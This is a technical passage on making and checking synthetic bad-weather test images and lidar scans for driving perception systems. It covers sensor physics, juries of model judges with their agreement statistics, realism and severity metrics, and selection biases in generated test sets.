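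For example, if a lidar can detect a certain object up to 150 metres away in clear air, the object's echo at 25 metres is 36 times the minimum the lidar needs, because the echo weakens with the square of the distance. The fog cuts this to 1.8 times the minimum, so the lidar still detects the object. At 40 metres, the clear-air echo is 14 times the minimum, but the fog leaves only 0.8% of it, so the lidar misses the object. The fog therefore reduces the lidar's range for this object from 150 metres to about 28. A camera may still faintly show a van at 40 metres, since 9% of the van's own colour gets through.

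Fog droplets reflect lidar light, which creates false points a few metres from the sensor. Snowflakes produce scattered points, and the spray behind a lorry can look like a solid object. A wet road may reflect the beam away from the sensor like a mirror, leaving a hole in the scan.

Bad weather affects radar less. Waymo relies on it to detect objects in heavy rain, fog and dust. Car radar typically has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so fog barely affects it. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength, so rain affects it more. Rain at 25 mm/h weakens the signal by roughly 10 decibels per kilometre, so the echo from a car 100 metres away loses about 37% of its power. Radar range depends on the fourth root of power, so the range falls by only about a tenth. Wet snow on the sensor's cover can degrade the signal more than snow in the air.

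Captioned photographs teach an image generator almost nothing about how weather affects lidar, because a photograph doesn't record the strength of a laser echo. The web has millions of pictures of fog but very few captioned lidar scans of it. Rare weather is also as scarce in driving fleets' lidar recordings as in their camera images.

Generating lidar from an edited camera image can go wrong in two ways. A model trained mostly on clear scans may put clean points on a car that real fog would hide from the laser. If the edited fog hides the car in the image, the model has no evidence of the car and may leave it out. The generated lidar then fails wherever the camera does, although engineers combine sensors because they tend to fail in different places.

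### Physics models for lidar

For fog and snow, it is safer to alter the real clear-weather scan with a physical model. A fog model goes through the scan point by point:

1. It multiplies the strength of the original echo by e^(−2βd).
2. It calculates the echo that the fog itself would return along the same beam.
3. If the fog's echo is stronger, it moves the point to the distance of that echo.
4. If neither echo is strong enough to detect, it deletes the point.

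A snow model places flakes at random along each lidar beam, and the snowfall rate sets their number and size. The model calculates how much of the beam each flake blocks and which echo is strongest. It can also weaken echoes from the road to imitate a wet surface.

These models have clear physical settings and don't move the objects that are still detected, but they need the echo strengths from the original recording and the sensor's detection threshold, which manufacturers don't always disclose. Most also assume that the fog is uniform. Dust and smoke are harder to model because their particles vary more in size and in how they absorb light.

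### Keeping camera and lidar consistent

The following procedure applies to a recorded drive with synchronised cameras and lidar:

1. Write one weather record for the whole clip, with figures such as visibility, snowfall rate and the sun's position.
2. Edit all the camera views together with a model that links both cameras and frames.
3. Estimate the fog density that the editor actually produced. The lidar supplies the distances, and the original video supplies the clear colours. If a wall 20 metres away has gone from a brightness of 60 to 144, and the fog's own brightness is 200, then (200 − 144) / (200 − 60) = 40% of its colour has survived. That gives a β of 0.046 and a visibility of about 65 metres.
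4. Use the median β from many such surfaces in the lidar model, even if the prompt asked for 50 metres. If the estimates vary widely between cameras or frames, reject the clip.
5. Apply the lidar model to the raw scan. A full sweep takes about 0.1 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h moves 2.8 metres, and stored scans often include a correction for this. Ren and colleagues undo that correction before they process the scan.
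6. Adjust the radar for rain, or leave it unchanged for fog.
7. Keep one set of object labels, but record separately whether each object remains detectable by camera, lidar and radar.

The tester can't estimate the severity of rain or snow as neatly from the image. For the lidar, they have to use the rate in the weather record and compare the result with the video by eye, so small differences in severity will remain.

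### Tests that expose disagreement

A program can check consistency over time by picking lidar points on fixed surfaces, such as walls and parked cars, and following them through the video using the recording car's known movement. Snow on a parked car's roof, for example, should still be there a second later. Clips recorded while the car is stationary are simpler to check, because apart from traffic, only things like falling snow and flickering lamps should change.

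Neighbouring cameras usually overlap at the edges, so comparing the same points in both images can reveal differences in fog density or snow cover. Sun direction needs a separate check because the shadows may fall outside the overlap. Projecting the lidar points on each labelled object into the video will show whether the camera editor has deleted or moved the object.

Testers can measure how much a mismatched lidar scan affects the result by running the perception system on different combinations of inputs. Suppose it finds 92% of pedestrians with foggy camera images and the original clear-air lidar scan, 71% with foggy images and a foggy scan, and 60% with foggy images alone. The clear-air scan then inflates the score by 21 points. For tracking, the baseline is again the clear clip run through the video generator without added weather.

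## Checking realism, severity and labels

A finished test image has to look like a real photograph of the condition, show weather as strong as the condition list specifies, and have labels that match the new picture. Each requirement needs its own check, because an image can meet two and fail the third. For example, thin haze may look real but be too weak for a tester who asked for 50 metres of visibility, and a convincing fog bank of the right density may hide a van that should still be visible, which makes the van's label wrong.

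### A jury of three models

Ruck and colleagues tested automatic checking on driving images. They picked 40 clear-day photographs at random from ACDC and used six tools to make fog, rain, snow and night versions of each, giving 160 images per tool. Two of the tools were the rule-based libraries imgaug and albumentations, and the other four were general image editors.

The model jury consisted of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge received the original photograph and its edited version, reasoned step by step and answered true or false. An image passed only if the condition looked real and everything else was unchanged, apart from things the weather would naturally hide. The prompts listed the evidence to look for, such as precipitation or wet surfaces for rain. Ruck and colleagues asked for true-or-false answers because language models tend to bunch their ratings around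 a few values on a scale.

The team also gave the judges 40 real ACDC images of each condition to see how often the jury would accept them. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that were "accept". The whole numbers are calculated from the paper's averages and rejection counts.

| Source of images | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Image Edit Plus | 97.5 | 93.3 | 92.5 | 95.8 | 94.8 |
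| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.4 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 95.8 | 90.2 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 91.6 | 81.7 | 85.8 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
| Flux Kontext | 73.9 | 66 | 92.5 | 17.6 | 62.6 |
| imgaug | 61.7 | 19 | 8 | 15.8 | 26.3 |
| albumentations | 64.2 | 17 | 3.3 | 12.5 | 24.2 |
| Real ACDC images | 99.2 | 93.3 | 91.7 | 100 | 96 |

The rule-based tools did best on fog, where they came fairly close to Flux, probably because lowering the contrast roughly imitates fog. For night, Flux did about as badly as the rule-based tools because it made many scenes almost black.

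The jury rejected real rain images in 6.7% of its verdicts and real snow images in 8.3%. Some of these images may show drizzle or patchy snow, and a few may have the wrong label, since Ruck and colleagues didn't check them by hand. They treat the acceptance rates for real images as practical ceilings, so a generator can't be expected to do much better than 93.3% for rain.

Qwen reached that ceiling, but this doesn't show that its rain is as realistic as real rain. The judges saw the real images alone and assessed only the weather, which is a different task from comparing a pair. Ruck and colleagues also note that generators may exaggerate the weather, which would make their images easier to accept than a photograph of light rain. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for real rain runs from 88.3% to 97.5%.

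### How far the judges agreed

Cohen's kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which the two judges gave the same verdict, and p_e is the share expected if each judge kept its acceptance rate but gave its verdicts at random. Claude accepted 75.9% of the edited images and GPT-4o accepted 72.2%, so they would agree on 0.759 × 0.722 + 0.241 × 0.278 = 61.5% of the images by chance. Their kappa was 0.69, which means they actually agreed on about 88%. Kappa was 0.45 between GPT-4o and Gemini. It was 0.37 between Claude and Gemini, which means they agreed on about 66% of the images, compared with the 47% expected by chance.

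On real images, kappa was only 0.13 to 0.33. Most of the drop comes from the way kappa corrects for chance agreement, although Ruck and colleagues suggest that the judges had different thresholds for realism. GPT-4o accepted 91.9% of the real images and Gemini 99.4%, so they would agree on about 91% by chance. Their kappa was 0.13 even though they agreed on more than nine images in ten. Anyone reporting kappa for a jury should therefore also report the percentage of images on which the judges agree.

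Gemini was the main source of disagreement on edited images, accepting just 43.8% of them. If Gemini had been the only judge, Qwen's acceptance rate would have been 85.0% and GPT-Image-1's 62.5%. With only Claude and GPT-4o, the rates would have been 99.7% and 97.5%. The four editors ranked in the same order each time, so the ranking is fairly dependable, but the acceptance rates depend on the choice of judges. For example, a minimum acceptance rate of 90% would admit three editors with Claude and GPT-4o as judges and none with Gemini alone.

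Ruck and colleagues averaged the verdicts, but someone building a test set has to accept or reject each image. All three judges accepted 40% of the edited images, all three rejected 18%, and they split on the other 42%. The choice between a majority rule and a unanimous one therefore affects a large part of the set, and the tester should choose the rule before seeing any detector results.

Ruck and colleagues also checked for favouritism between models from the same company. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 65.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's rain images, while the whole jury accepted 86.7%. They read this gap as self-criticism, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was stricter on every tool. Its acceptance rate was 24 percentage points lower than the other two judges' for Google's images and 35 points lower for OpenAI's. The larger gap for OpenAI doesn't support self-criticism, but it doesn't prove favouritism either, because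 OpenAI's images may have had more faults.

### Why the jury rejected images

A second panel of models read the judges' explanations and sorted the rejections by reason. For imgaug, 97.5% of the classifications were for unrealistic appearance alone. Altered content was the only reason in 74.0% of classifications for GPT-Image-1 and 66.7% for Qwen, although Qwen had just 25 rejections. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception among the better editors, with 58% of its classifications for appearance alone.

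This difference matters when choosing a tool. Unrealistic images from a rule-based filter are usually easy to spot, and their labels are still correct, but a rejected image from a good editor may look perfectly real and be missing a car.

The sorting was indirect, because each judge had given a single verdict covering both appearance and content. The panel's three models were unanimous on 97.4% of the rejections when deciding whether appearance was at fault, but on 88.6% when deciding whether content was. An explanation such as "objects are obscured" could describe a deleted car or ordinary fog. Ruck and colleagues suggest using separate judges for appearance and content. A tester can also give a judge an enlarged crop around each labelled object, so that the judge is less likely to miss small ones.

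### What is known about judges and people

Ruck and colleagues used no human raters. They cite a survey of general image editing in which model scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.72 to 0.94, but they warn against assuming the same for road weather. *ACE-LoRA* (2026) reports a smaller comparison on 90 general edits. The model judge and human experts agreed on the better of two edits in 83% of cases, ranging from 70% to 95% across six kinds of task. These results give good reason to expect a jury to be useful, but no one has measured how often it would agree with people about road-weather images.

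Newer judges have problems too, and their verdicts can shift for reasons that should not matter. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, tested five judges, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5, on 1,196 edits. Telling the judge that most other evaluators liked the edit raised the ratings of all five. When a judge had to choose between two edits, swapping their order reversed up to 60.9% of its choices, while repeating the question reversed at most 10.5%.

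Ruck's yes-or-no design doesn't involve choosing between candidates, so it doesn't have that order problem, but other effects could still matter. Adding padding around the image changed some ratings, and repeating the same request to GPT-5.5 moved its ratings by about one point out of ten. A tester should keep image sizes and borders the same, leave out the generator's name and other judges' verdicts, and ask about a sample of images more than once.

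### Distance from real bad weather

As a second measure of realism, Ruck and colleagues compared the edited images with real ones numerically. They used CLIP and DINOv3, a network from Meta that learns from images without captions, to turn each image into an embedding. For each condition they then calculated the mean embedding μ of the real images and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new image x from that group is

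d = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

When each image has only one number, the distance is how many standard deviations that number is from the mean. If real fog images have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on some feature, an image with a value of 16 has a distance of 3.

Much of an embedding describes streets, buildings and traffic rather than weather. The relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to remove that part. It subtracts the distance to a background group, which here contains the real images of all four conditions:

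d_rel = d_condition − d_background

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) proposed the idea in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* as a way to detect images that differ only slightly from a network's training data. They found that many small contributions from shared features can outweigh those from the few features that matter.

Their version subtracts squared distances, whereas Ruck and colleagues take the square roots first. Suppose the weather features contribute 9 to the squared distance from the fog group and 1 to the squared distance from the background, and street features add 16 to both. Subtracting the squared distances gives 25 − 17 = 8, the same as without the street features. Taking square roots first gives 5 − 4.1 = 0.9, compared with 3 − 1 = 2 without them, so Ruck and colleagues' method removes only part of the street's influence.

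In CLIP's embedding space, the editors' average distances were 46.5 for GPT-Image-1, 53.7 for Qwen, 57.8 for Gemini and 99.9 for Flux. The rule-based tools averaged 201.5 and 299.6. This supports the jury's main finding that the editors were more realistic, though GPT-Image-1 came first here and only third with the jury. Real images the team had held back scored 0.2 to 3.2. Edited images can hardly match that, because the held-back images came from the same recordings as the reference group. That group had only about 800 images per condition, which is few for embeddings of 768 or 1,024 numbers, so the ranking is more informative than the distances.

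The two methods disagreed most about night images. The jury accepted 95.8% of Qwen's night images, but their average distance was 185, compared with 6 for its snow images and 15 for its fog images. Some nearly black Flux images that all three judges rejected had distances of 92 to 142, while well-lit night scenes from Gemini and Qwen that all three accepted had distances of 337 to 406. Ruck and colleagues conclude that overall brightness and colour dominate the embeddings at night, so an image with nothing visible can be closer to real night images than one with plausible street lamps.

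They favour the jury's verdict after inspecting the most extreme disagreements themselves. That is reasonable for the black images, but the large distances may also reflect a real fault. The editing prompt asked for an "evening/twilight atmosphere" in which objects stayed clearly visible, so the accepted images could be convincing pictures of dusk but too bright to stand in for ACDC's nights. When a jury's verdict and a distance conflict like this, the tester should compare the brightness of the edited and real images before dismissing either result.

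The distance can also be misleading in daylight. Some rule-based "rain" images were very close to the real rain images by this measure, even though they showed no rain or wet road, only a blue tint.

### Gen4Seg's filters and its comparison with ACDC

Yin and colleagues filter the images from their Gen4Seg pipeline in two stages. The first rejects whole images by a match between picture and text. CLIP gives embeddings of the original and edited images and of the original and edited captions. The program then compares the direction in which the image changed with the direction in which the caption changed:

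ρ = (ΔI · ΔT) / (|ΔI| |ΔT|)

If adding "in heavy snow" moves the caption by (1, 0) and the edit moves the image by (3, 4), ρ is 3/5 = 0.6, so much of the change was something other than the requested snow. The program also checks that the edited image still resembles the original and matches the new caption.

The second stage removes doubtful pixels from the scoring. UperNet, a segmentation network trained on real images, processes each edited image. At every pixel, the program computes the loss −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct class. It drops the pixel's label if the loss is more than twice or less than half the average for that class on real images. If the average loss for cars is 0.2, a car pixel keeps its label when its loss is between 0.1 and 0.4, which means the network gave "car" a probability between 67% and 90%.

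This catches places where the edit has painted over an object such as a car, because the network no longer finds it. But heavy snow on a real car can also push the probability below 67%, and that is a failure a weather test should count. Yin and colleagues recognize this problem and chose the factor of 2 to avoid removing too much. Stronger networks flagged more. In a trial with 200 images, UperNet flagged more than a tenth of the area in 14 images, and Mask2Former did so in 23. People did the final cleaning by hand. The next section covers how such filters distort the failure rate.

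Yin and colleagues also edited Cityscapes photographs and compared the results with other synthetic sets, using ACDC's real images as the standard. Multi-weather is an older set made with image-translation networks, and SHIFT comes from a simulator. In *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) made Foggy Cityscapes by adding fog to real photographs with a physical model.

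The comparison uses two measures. CLIP accuracy is the share of edited images that match the new caption better than the old one. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far apart two sets of images are, and lower is better. It compares the means and covariances of features taken from a standard network called Inception. For a single feature, FID is (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². If one set has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, the FID is 4 + 1 = 5.

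| CLIP accuracy / FID | Snow | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen4Seg | 100% / 151 | 98.9% / 143 | 99.9% / 137 | 96.5% / 187 |
| GenVal | 77.0% / 165 | 87.0% / 172 | 89.6% / 155 | 71.3% / 182 |
| Multi-weather | 16.3% / 197 | 85.2% / 190 | – | 90.6% / 154 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | – | – | 94.0% / 164 | – |
| SHIFT | – | 98.0% / 242 | 95.5% / 273 | 91.4% / 274 |

Gen4Seg did best on both measures in snow, rain and fog. At night, its FID was clearly worse than Multi-weather's and slightly worse than GenVal's. Yin and colleagues suspect that diffusion models have trouble changing brightness and light.

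Neither measure is strong evidence of realism here. An image counts as correct if it matches "snow" even slightly better than the original caption, and Gen4Seg's first filter already selects for a good match in CLIP. It is also unclear which images the FID scores were measured against. Yin and colleagues state that they used ACDC images taken in normal conditions. If so, an edit could score better by keeping more of the clear day, and darker night images would score worse for being dark. Yet the paper lists ACDC's own FID as zero in every condition, which wouldn't result from comparing real night images with clear ones. A tester who uses FID should compare fog with real fog and night with real night. FID describes a set of images, so it can't identify a bad one.

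Even then, FID partly measures how strong the weather is. When Tijink and colleagues varied the settings of their rain renderer and compared the results with real ACDC rain, rain intensity changed the FID more than fog density or any puddle setting did. A correct image of a cloudburst may therefore get a poor realism score because the reference images show lighter rain.

### Measuring the fog

Fog is the one condition whose strength a tester can measure fairly directly in a finished image. Take two neighbouring surfaces at the same distance d, such as a pale wall and a dark door. Fog adds the same grey to both, so that part cancels when one brightness is subtracted from the other. What remains is

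contrast in fog = contrast in clear air × e^(−βd)

As before, β is about 3 divided by the visibility. The World Meteorological Organization's *Measurement of Visibility* gives the same relation. At 50 metres of visibility, β is 0.06 per metre, so two surfaces 30 metres away keep e^(−1.8) = 17% of the contrast between them.

The fog densities below are four of the five settings in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019).

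| Visibility | β per metre | Contrast left at 10 m | At 30 m | At 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 0.005 | 95% | 86% | 74% |
| 300 m | 0.01 | 90% | 74% | 55% |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 74% | 41% | 17% |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 55% | 17% | 3% |

Suppose the wall and door are 30 metres away and differ by 120 brightness levels in the original photograph. If they differ by 20 in the edited one, 17% of the contrast remains and the fog matches the requested visibility of 50 metres. If they differ by 48, 40% remains, which gives β = 0.031 and a visibility of about 98 metres, so the fog is only about half as dense as requested. A detector's score on this image should be recorded under the lighter fog, even if the image looks realistic.

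A second pair of surfaces shows whether the fog thickens properly with distance. In 50-metre fog, 41% of the contrast should remain at 15 metres. If only 17% remains there too, the editor has applied the same grey layer across the whole picture. One of Ruck's judges rejected an albumentations image for this fault, because the foreground had faded about as much as the distant buildings.

The tester first has to convert both images so that brightness is proportional to light, which it isn't in ordinary image files. The distance must also be accurate, since a 10% error in distance causes a 10% error in visibility. Sakaridis and colleagues found large holes and errors in the distances that Cityscapes derives from its stereo cameras, so broad, flat walls are safer to use than thin poles. Surfaces with little contrast left are unreliable. At 60 metres in dense fog, a difference of 120 levels shrinks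 to about 3, which image noise can hide.

*Feasibility study of fog detection and visibility*, from the Dutch weather service KNMI, describes a related problem with estimating visibility from camera images. On a foggy day, the estimates were far too high because no suitable dark objects were still visible, while bright targets made them far too low. An edited photograph is easier to measure because the original shows how much contrast each surface had before the edit. As with video, it is best to take the median of many such estimates.

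### Rain, snow and night

WMO warns that the relationship between light loss and visibility should be used more carefully in rain, snow and blowing sand. At night, the distance at which a lamp is visible also depends on its intensity and on the other lights around it. No equally simple formula converts a picture of rain into a rainfall rate in mm/h.

A tester can at least check that the images are in the right order of severity. If the prompts ask for light, moderate and heavy snow on the same street, each image should show more snow than the last. *muSync-GS* (2026), a method for adding weather to driving video, automates this check. It uses CLIP to measure how much better the frames match a description of rain or snow than a description of dry weather, then calculates the rank correlation between that difference and the precipitation setting. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is perfect,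 but the amounts can still be wrong, since all three images could show blizzards of increasing strength.

Rendered images can provide a scale for comparison. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) describes scenes from the KITTI dataset with weather at nine strengths, each with the same street, labels and random seed for the particles. Tijink's renderer produces ten levels of rain in a similar way. A tester could render such a series from the original photograph and ask several people which two levels the prompted image falls between. Their answers would be rough but more informative than the word "heavy" in the prompt.

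### Label errors that survive a jury

Checking labels automatically is hard because weather hides objects that are still there. In *RealWeather*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a video editor to preserve lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians. They used SAM3, a segmentation model that finds objects from a text prompt, to outline them before and after the edit, and rewarded a high overlap between the outlines. But they considered the overlap between outlines from clear and bad weather unreliable, so they calculated the reward with the weather prompt switched off.

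A tester can use the same overlap to measure how often an editor damages objects when it isn't adding weather. In weather images, the overlap is useful mainly for nearby objects. In 50-metre fog, objects 20 metres away keep 30% of their contrast, so a car that SAM3 can't find at that distance is worth a closer look. A person still has to check distant objects.

Suppose an editor produces 1,000 images and changes a labelled object in 100 of them. The jury catches 70 of these and wrongly rejects 5% of the 900 sound images, which is 45. It accepts the other 855 sound images and the 30 damaged ones it missed, 885 in all. The share of damaged images falls from 10% to 3.4%.

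That may still be too many. Suppose each of the 885 accepted images has one labelled pedestrian, and the editor has deleted that pedestrian from the 30 damaged images. A detector that misses 5% of the pedestrians actually present will miss about 43 of 855. The test will also count the 30 deleted pedestrians as misses, giving 73 out of 885, or 8.2%. This is almost two-thirds higher than the true miss rate, and a perfect detector would appear to miss 3.4% of pedestrians.

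A second jury would leave 9 damaged images if it caught 70% of the remaining 30. It will probably catch fewer, because the first jury has already removed the obvious cases and similar models tend to miss the same small figures. Close-up crops or a human check are more likely to reveal the rest.

The catch rate in this example is invented, and a real one has to be measured. One way is to erase some labelled objects from sound edited images and count how many of these planted errors the jury finds at each object size. Huang and colleagues calibrated their own model-based checkers similarly, using known damage to test whether the checkers detected it and unchanged images to test for false alarms.

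The other check is to have people inspect a random sample of the accepted images. If 3.4% of the accepted images were damaged, a sample of 200 would contain about seven damaged ones. If careful inspection finds none in 200, the tester can be about 95% confident that less than 1.5% of the accepted images are damaged.

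## Selection biases and how to correct for them

A test set can give the wrong failure rate even if every image in it is realistic and correctly labelled. The failure rate also depends on which conditions the tester prompted, which scenes the generator produced and which images the filter kept. Each of these steps can cause selection bias, and inspecting images one at a time won't reveal it.

### The rate a tester wants and the rate a test set gives

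Let the loss ℓ(x) be 1 if the detector misses a pedestrian in image x and 0 if it finds her. The failure rate over real weather is then

R = Σ_c w(c) · E_p[ℓ(x)]

Here w(c) is the share of driving in condition c, and E_p is the average over p(x|c), the images a car's camera would record in that condition. Moderate and severe fog can count as separate conditions.

A prompted test set measures something else. The tester decides what share q(c) of the images to request for each condition. The generator draws them from its own distribution, g(x|c), and a filter keeps each one with probability a(x). The score is

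S = Σ_c q(c) · E_g[a(x)ℓ(x)] / Σ_c q(c) · E_g[a(x)]

Two imaginary scores help to separate the causes of the difference. Let G be the score on all the generated images before filtering, and let M be the same score with the real shares w(c) in place of the prompted shares q(c). Then

S − R = (S − G) + (G − M) + (M − R)

S − G is the effect of the filter, G − M is the effect of prompt choice, and M − R is the effect of the generator and, for edits, of the source photographs. These effects can have opposite signs, so a score may be about right only because two large errors cancel.

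### Prompt choice

If nobody lists a condition, it will be missing from the test set, and later weighting cannot correct for that. Testers tend to list weather that has a name. They think of "heavy snow" sooner than the dirty spray behind a lorry on a thawing motorway, although many cars drive through spray more often than heavy snow.

The captions that generators learn from have similar gaps. According to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), people who caption images systematically leave out some kinds of information, and models trained on those captions then do badly at reasoning that requires it. If few captions mention a damp road under a dull sky, a generator has fewer labelled examples from which to learn what a prompt for one means.

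In DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5, a language model rewrites each prompt before the image model receives it, and users typically can't switch this off. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues submitted 280 everyday prompts to these systems, first with no place specified and then with 31 pairings of a language and a country or region (*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, 2026). For Finland, all three systems repeatedly added words such as "snow", "pine" and "birch", even to prompts about advertising or politics. If a tester asks for rain on a Finnish road, the rewritten prompt may therefore include snow as well.

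Urman and colleagues tested whether the added words changed the pictures by giving the original and rewritten prompts to two open image models that do no rewriting. Kangaroos became distinctive of the Australian images, and cobblestones of the British ones, only with the rewritten prompts. This experiment covered English prompts for four countries, plus a smaller study of Switzerland. All three systems returned the rewritten prompt through their programming interfaces, so a tester can easily save it and look for weather words that nobody requested.

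Translating the prompts is a less dependable way to get variety. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, gave seven generators the same requests, in 14 languages, for pictures of people. In at least two languages, the language of the prompt influenced six of the seven generators more than the nationality it named. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Where Culture Fades*, found that prompts in other languages often produced culturally neutral or English-biased images.

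*Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) compares translating a prompt with naming a country in it, and scores the values that the resulting images express. Switching from English to Chinese clearly shifted the scores in only 1 of 216 comparisons, while adding a reference to China to an English prompt did so in 9 of 72. These scores are only indirect evidence about roads, but naming the place looks like the better method, with language as a secondary variation. Translation may have no effect in some systems, since DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every rewritten prompt in English.

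### What the generator draws

If the prompt doesn't specify the place, the generator tends to fill in a typical one. In *AI's Blind Spots*, Beneduce, Luca and Lepri (2025) prompted two open generators for street-view photographs of every US state, every state capital and "USA" alone, generating 150 images per prompt. They used a version of FID to measure how far apart the sets were.

FLUX.1-schnell's "USA" images were closest to those for New Jersey (a distance of 332) and farthest from those for Hawaii (2,595). Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's were closest to those for Illinois (414) and farthest from those for Arizona (3,353). Yet both models could draw desert streets when the prompt named a desert state. A prompt for a dust storm in the USA may therefore show the storm on a big-city street, although dust storms are far more common in Arizona than in New Jersey. Naming a town doesn't always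 help, since Stable Diffusion gave Olympia, the capital of Washington State, buildings that looked ancient Greek.

The scenes also vary less than real ones. In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) generated 160,000 images of ten everyday things, including cars, in 16 countries. A vision-language model answered questions about each image, such as what type of road was visible. They scored the variety of answers as (e^H − 1) / (n − 1), where H is the entropy of the answers and n is the number of possible answers. If the possible answers are paved and unpaved, the score is 0 when every road is paved, 0.53 when 85% are, and 1 when half are.

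Backgrounds averaged 0.31 in the generated images and 0.42 in a collection of real photographs from many countries, while objects averaged 0.44 and 0.60, respectively. Dirt or gravel roads appeared in 77% of the pictures of cars in Nigeria, and paved roads appeared in 85% of those from the United States. In every country, most backgrounds were quiet and empty. This is a serious shortcoming for a pedestrian test because such scenes include few people partly hidden behind vans.

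Newer generators don't necessarily produce more varied images. In *GeoDiv*, Stable Diffusion 2.1 was the most varied of the four models and FLUX.1 the least, though the differences were modest. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) cites earlier work in which newer models were more realistic and consistent but less diverse. Replacing DALL-E 2 with a newer model may remove the cartoonish tornadoes in WEDGE but narrow the range of streets.

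Part of the cause is the training data. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify the countries that captions in three large datasets referred to. Among English captions that named a place, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% and South America for 1.8%, compared with 26.4% for South America in Spanish captions.

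The same paper compares real photographs with images from an old generator, Stable Diffusion 1.3. It measures realism, the share of generated images that resemble some real image, and coverage, the share of real images that resemble some generated one. Realism was moderate to high, but coverage was close to zero, and the real photographs were 2.7 times as diverse as the generated images. A model jury checks only realism, so it could accept 95% of a test set in which nothing resembles most of the scenes a car will meet.

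Developers' selection of training images may also favour dramatic weather. Many use the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, an automatic scorer, both to select training images and to evaluate generators, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026). *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that images with little colour or too much text received low aesthetic scores, while artistic or professional-looking images received high ones. Ordinary fog is grey and a wet windscreen rarely looks artistic, so filtering by score could remove such images and keep those of sunlit mist and towering storm clouds. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require counting weather images before and after filtering.

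Extra images from the same prompt add less variety than a tester might expect. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) found surprisingly little variation when sampling SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1-schnell repeatedly with one fixed prompt. If a tester makes 50 images from one prompt and the detector's results on any two of them have a correlation of 0.1, the 50 images carry about as much information as 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 8.5 independent ones. Ten prompts with five images each would usually be better.

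Using a second generator also helps, because each one tends to repeat certain imagery. *ACVA-Bench* (2026) shows that GPT-Image-2 produced rings and hearts whenever the prompt was "marriage", while other models depicted abstract ideas differently. If a detector's score in fog differs greatly between images from two generators, at least one of the scores is misleading.

### Severity

If generators exaggerate weather, as Ruck and colleagues suspect, a test set can contain too much severe weather even when the prompts are right. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians in moderate fog and 50% in severe fog. A tester requests 1,000 images of moderate fog, but 300 of them turn out severe. The measured miss rate for moderate fog will be 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% = 22%, more than double the correct 10%.

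Comparing the generated images with ACDC may not reveal a bias toward severe weather, because ACDC includes only stretches of road where the weather was intense. Sorting the images by measured severity is better than relying on the severity word in the prompt. For fog, the tester can measure the loss of contrast between surfaces at known distances.

Physical settings can define the severity bands. *WeatherReasonSeg* (2026) sets the fog density β to 0.32 for light fog, 1.2 for moderate and 2.0 for heavy, and uses 200, 700 or 1,000 groups of streaks for rain. Others can reuse these fog densities only if the distance scale is stated. If 0.32 were a density per metre, "light" fog would limit visibility to about 9 metres, so the distances must be in some other unit.

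Real weather is also uneven. A fog bank may cover one junction, and slush may lie only between the wheel tracks. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that their video editor takes the type and intensity of the weather mainly from the text prompt and gives no fine control over where the weather appears. A test set made with such a tool will probably contain too much uniform weather and too few sudden changes.

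### Source images

An edited photograph keeps the street scene of the original. If a tester adds snow to clear-day pictures from Cityscapes, every scene will have a European road layout and dry-day traffic, and the trees may be in full leaf.

Weather changes what people do as well as what a camera can see. In heavy rain, pedestrians hold umbrellas that hide their heads, drivers turn on their headlights, and many cyclists stay at home. After heavy snow, ploughs leave banks along the kerb and people walk in the road. An image editor prompted to keep everything else identical will make none of these changes. The resulting bias could make the test too hard or too easy. A summer scene edited to show a blizzard contains too many cyclists, who are hard to detect, but pedestrians are easier to detect without umbrellas or snowbanks in front of them.

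An experiment with Indian roads suggests how much layout matters. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) gave a ControlNet the label maps of Cityscapes photographs and added "in india" to the captions. The resulting images could look Indian, but their roads, cars and pedestrians stayed where they were in the European originals. The team then scored 40 segmentation networks on these images and on real Indian ones. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.71 when the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.93 when they came from the larger SDXL.

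European layouts therefore didn't prevent a good overall ranking of the networks, at least with the better generator. But the scores for individual classes were less reliable. For bicycles, the correlation was −0.16, which Loiseau and colleagues link to how seldom bicycles appear in the Indian data. A tester who cares about cyclists could easily miss this if the average is good.

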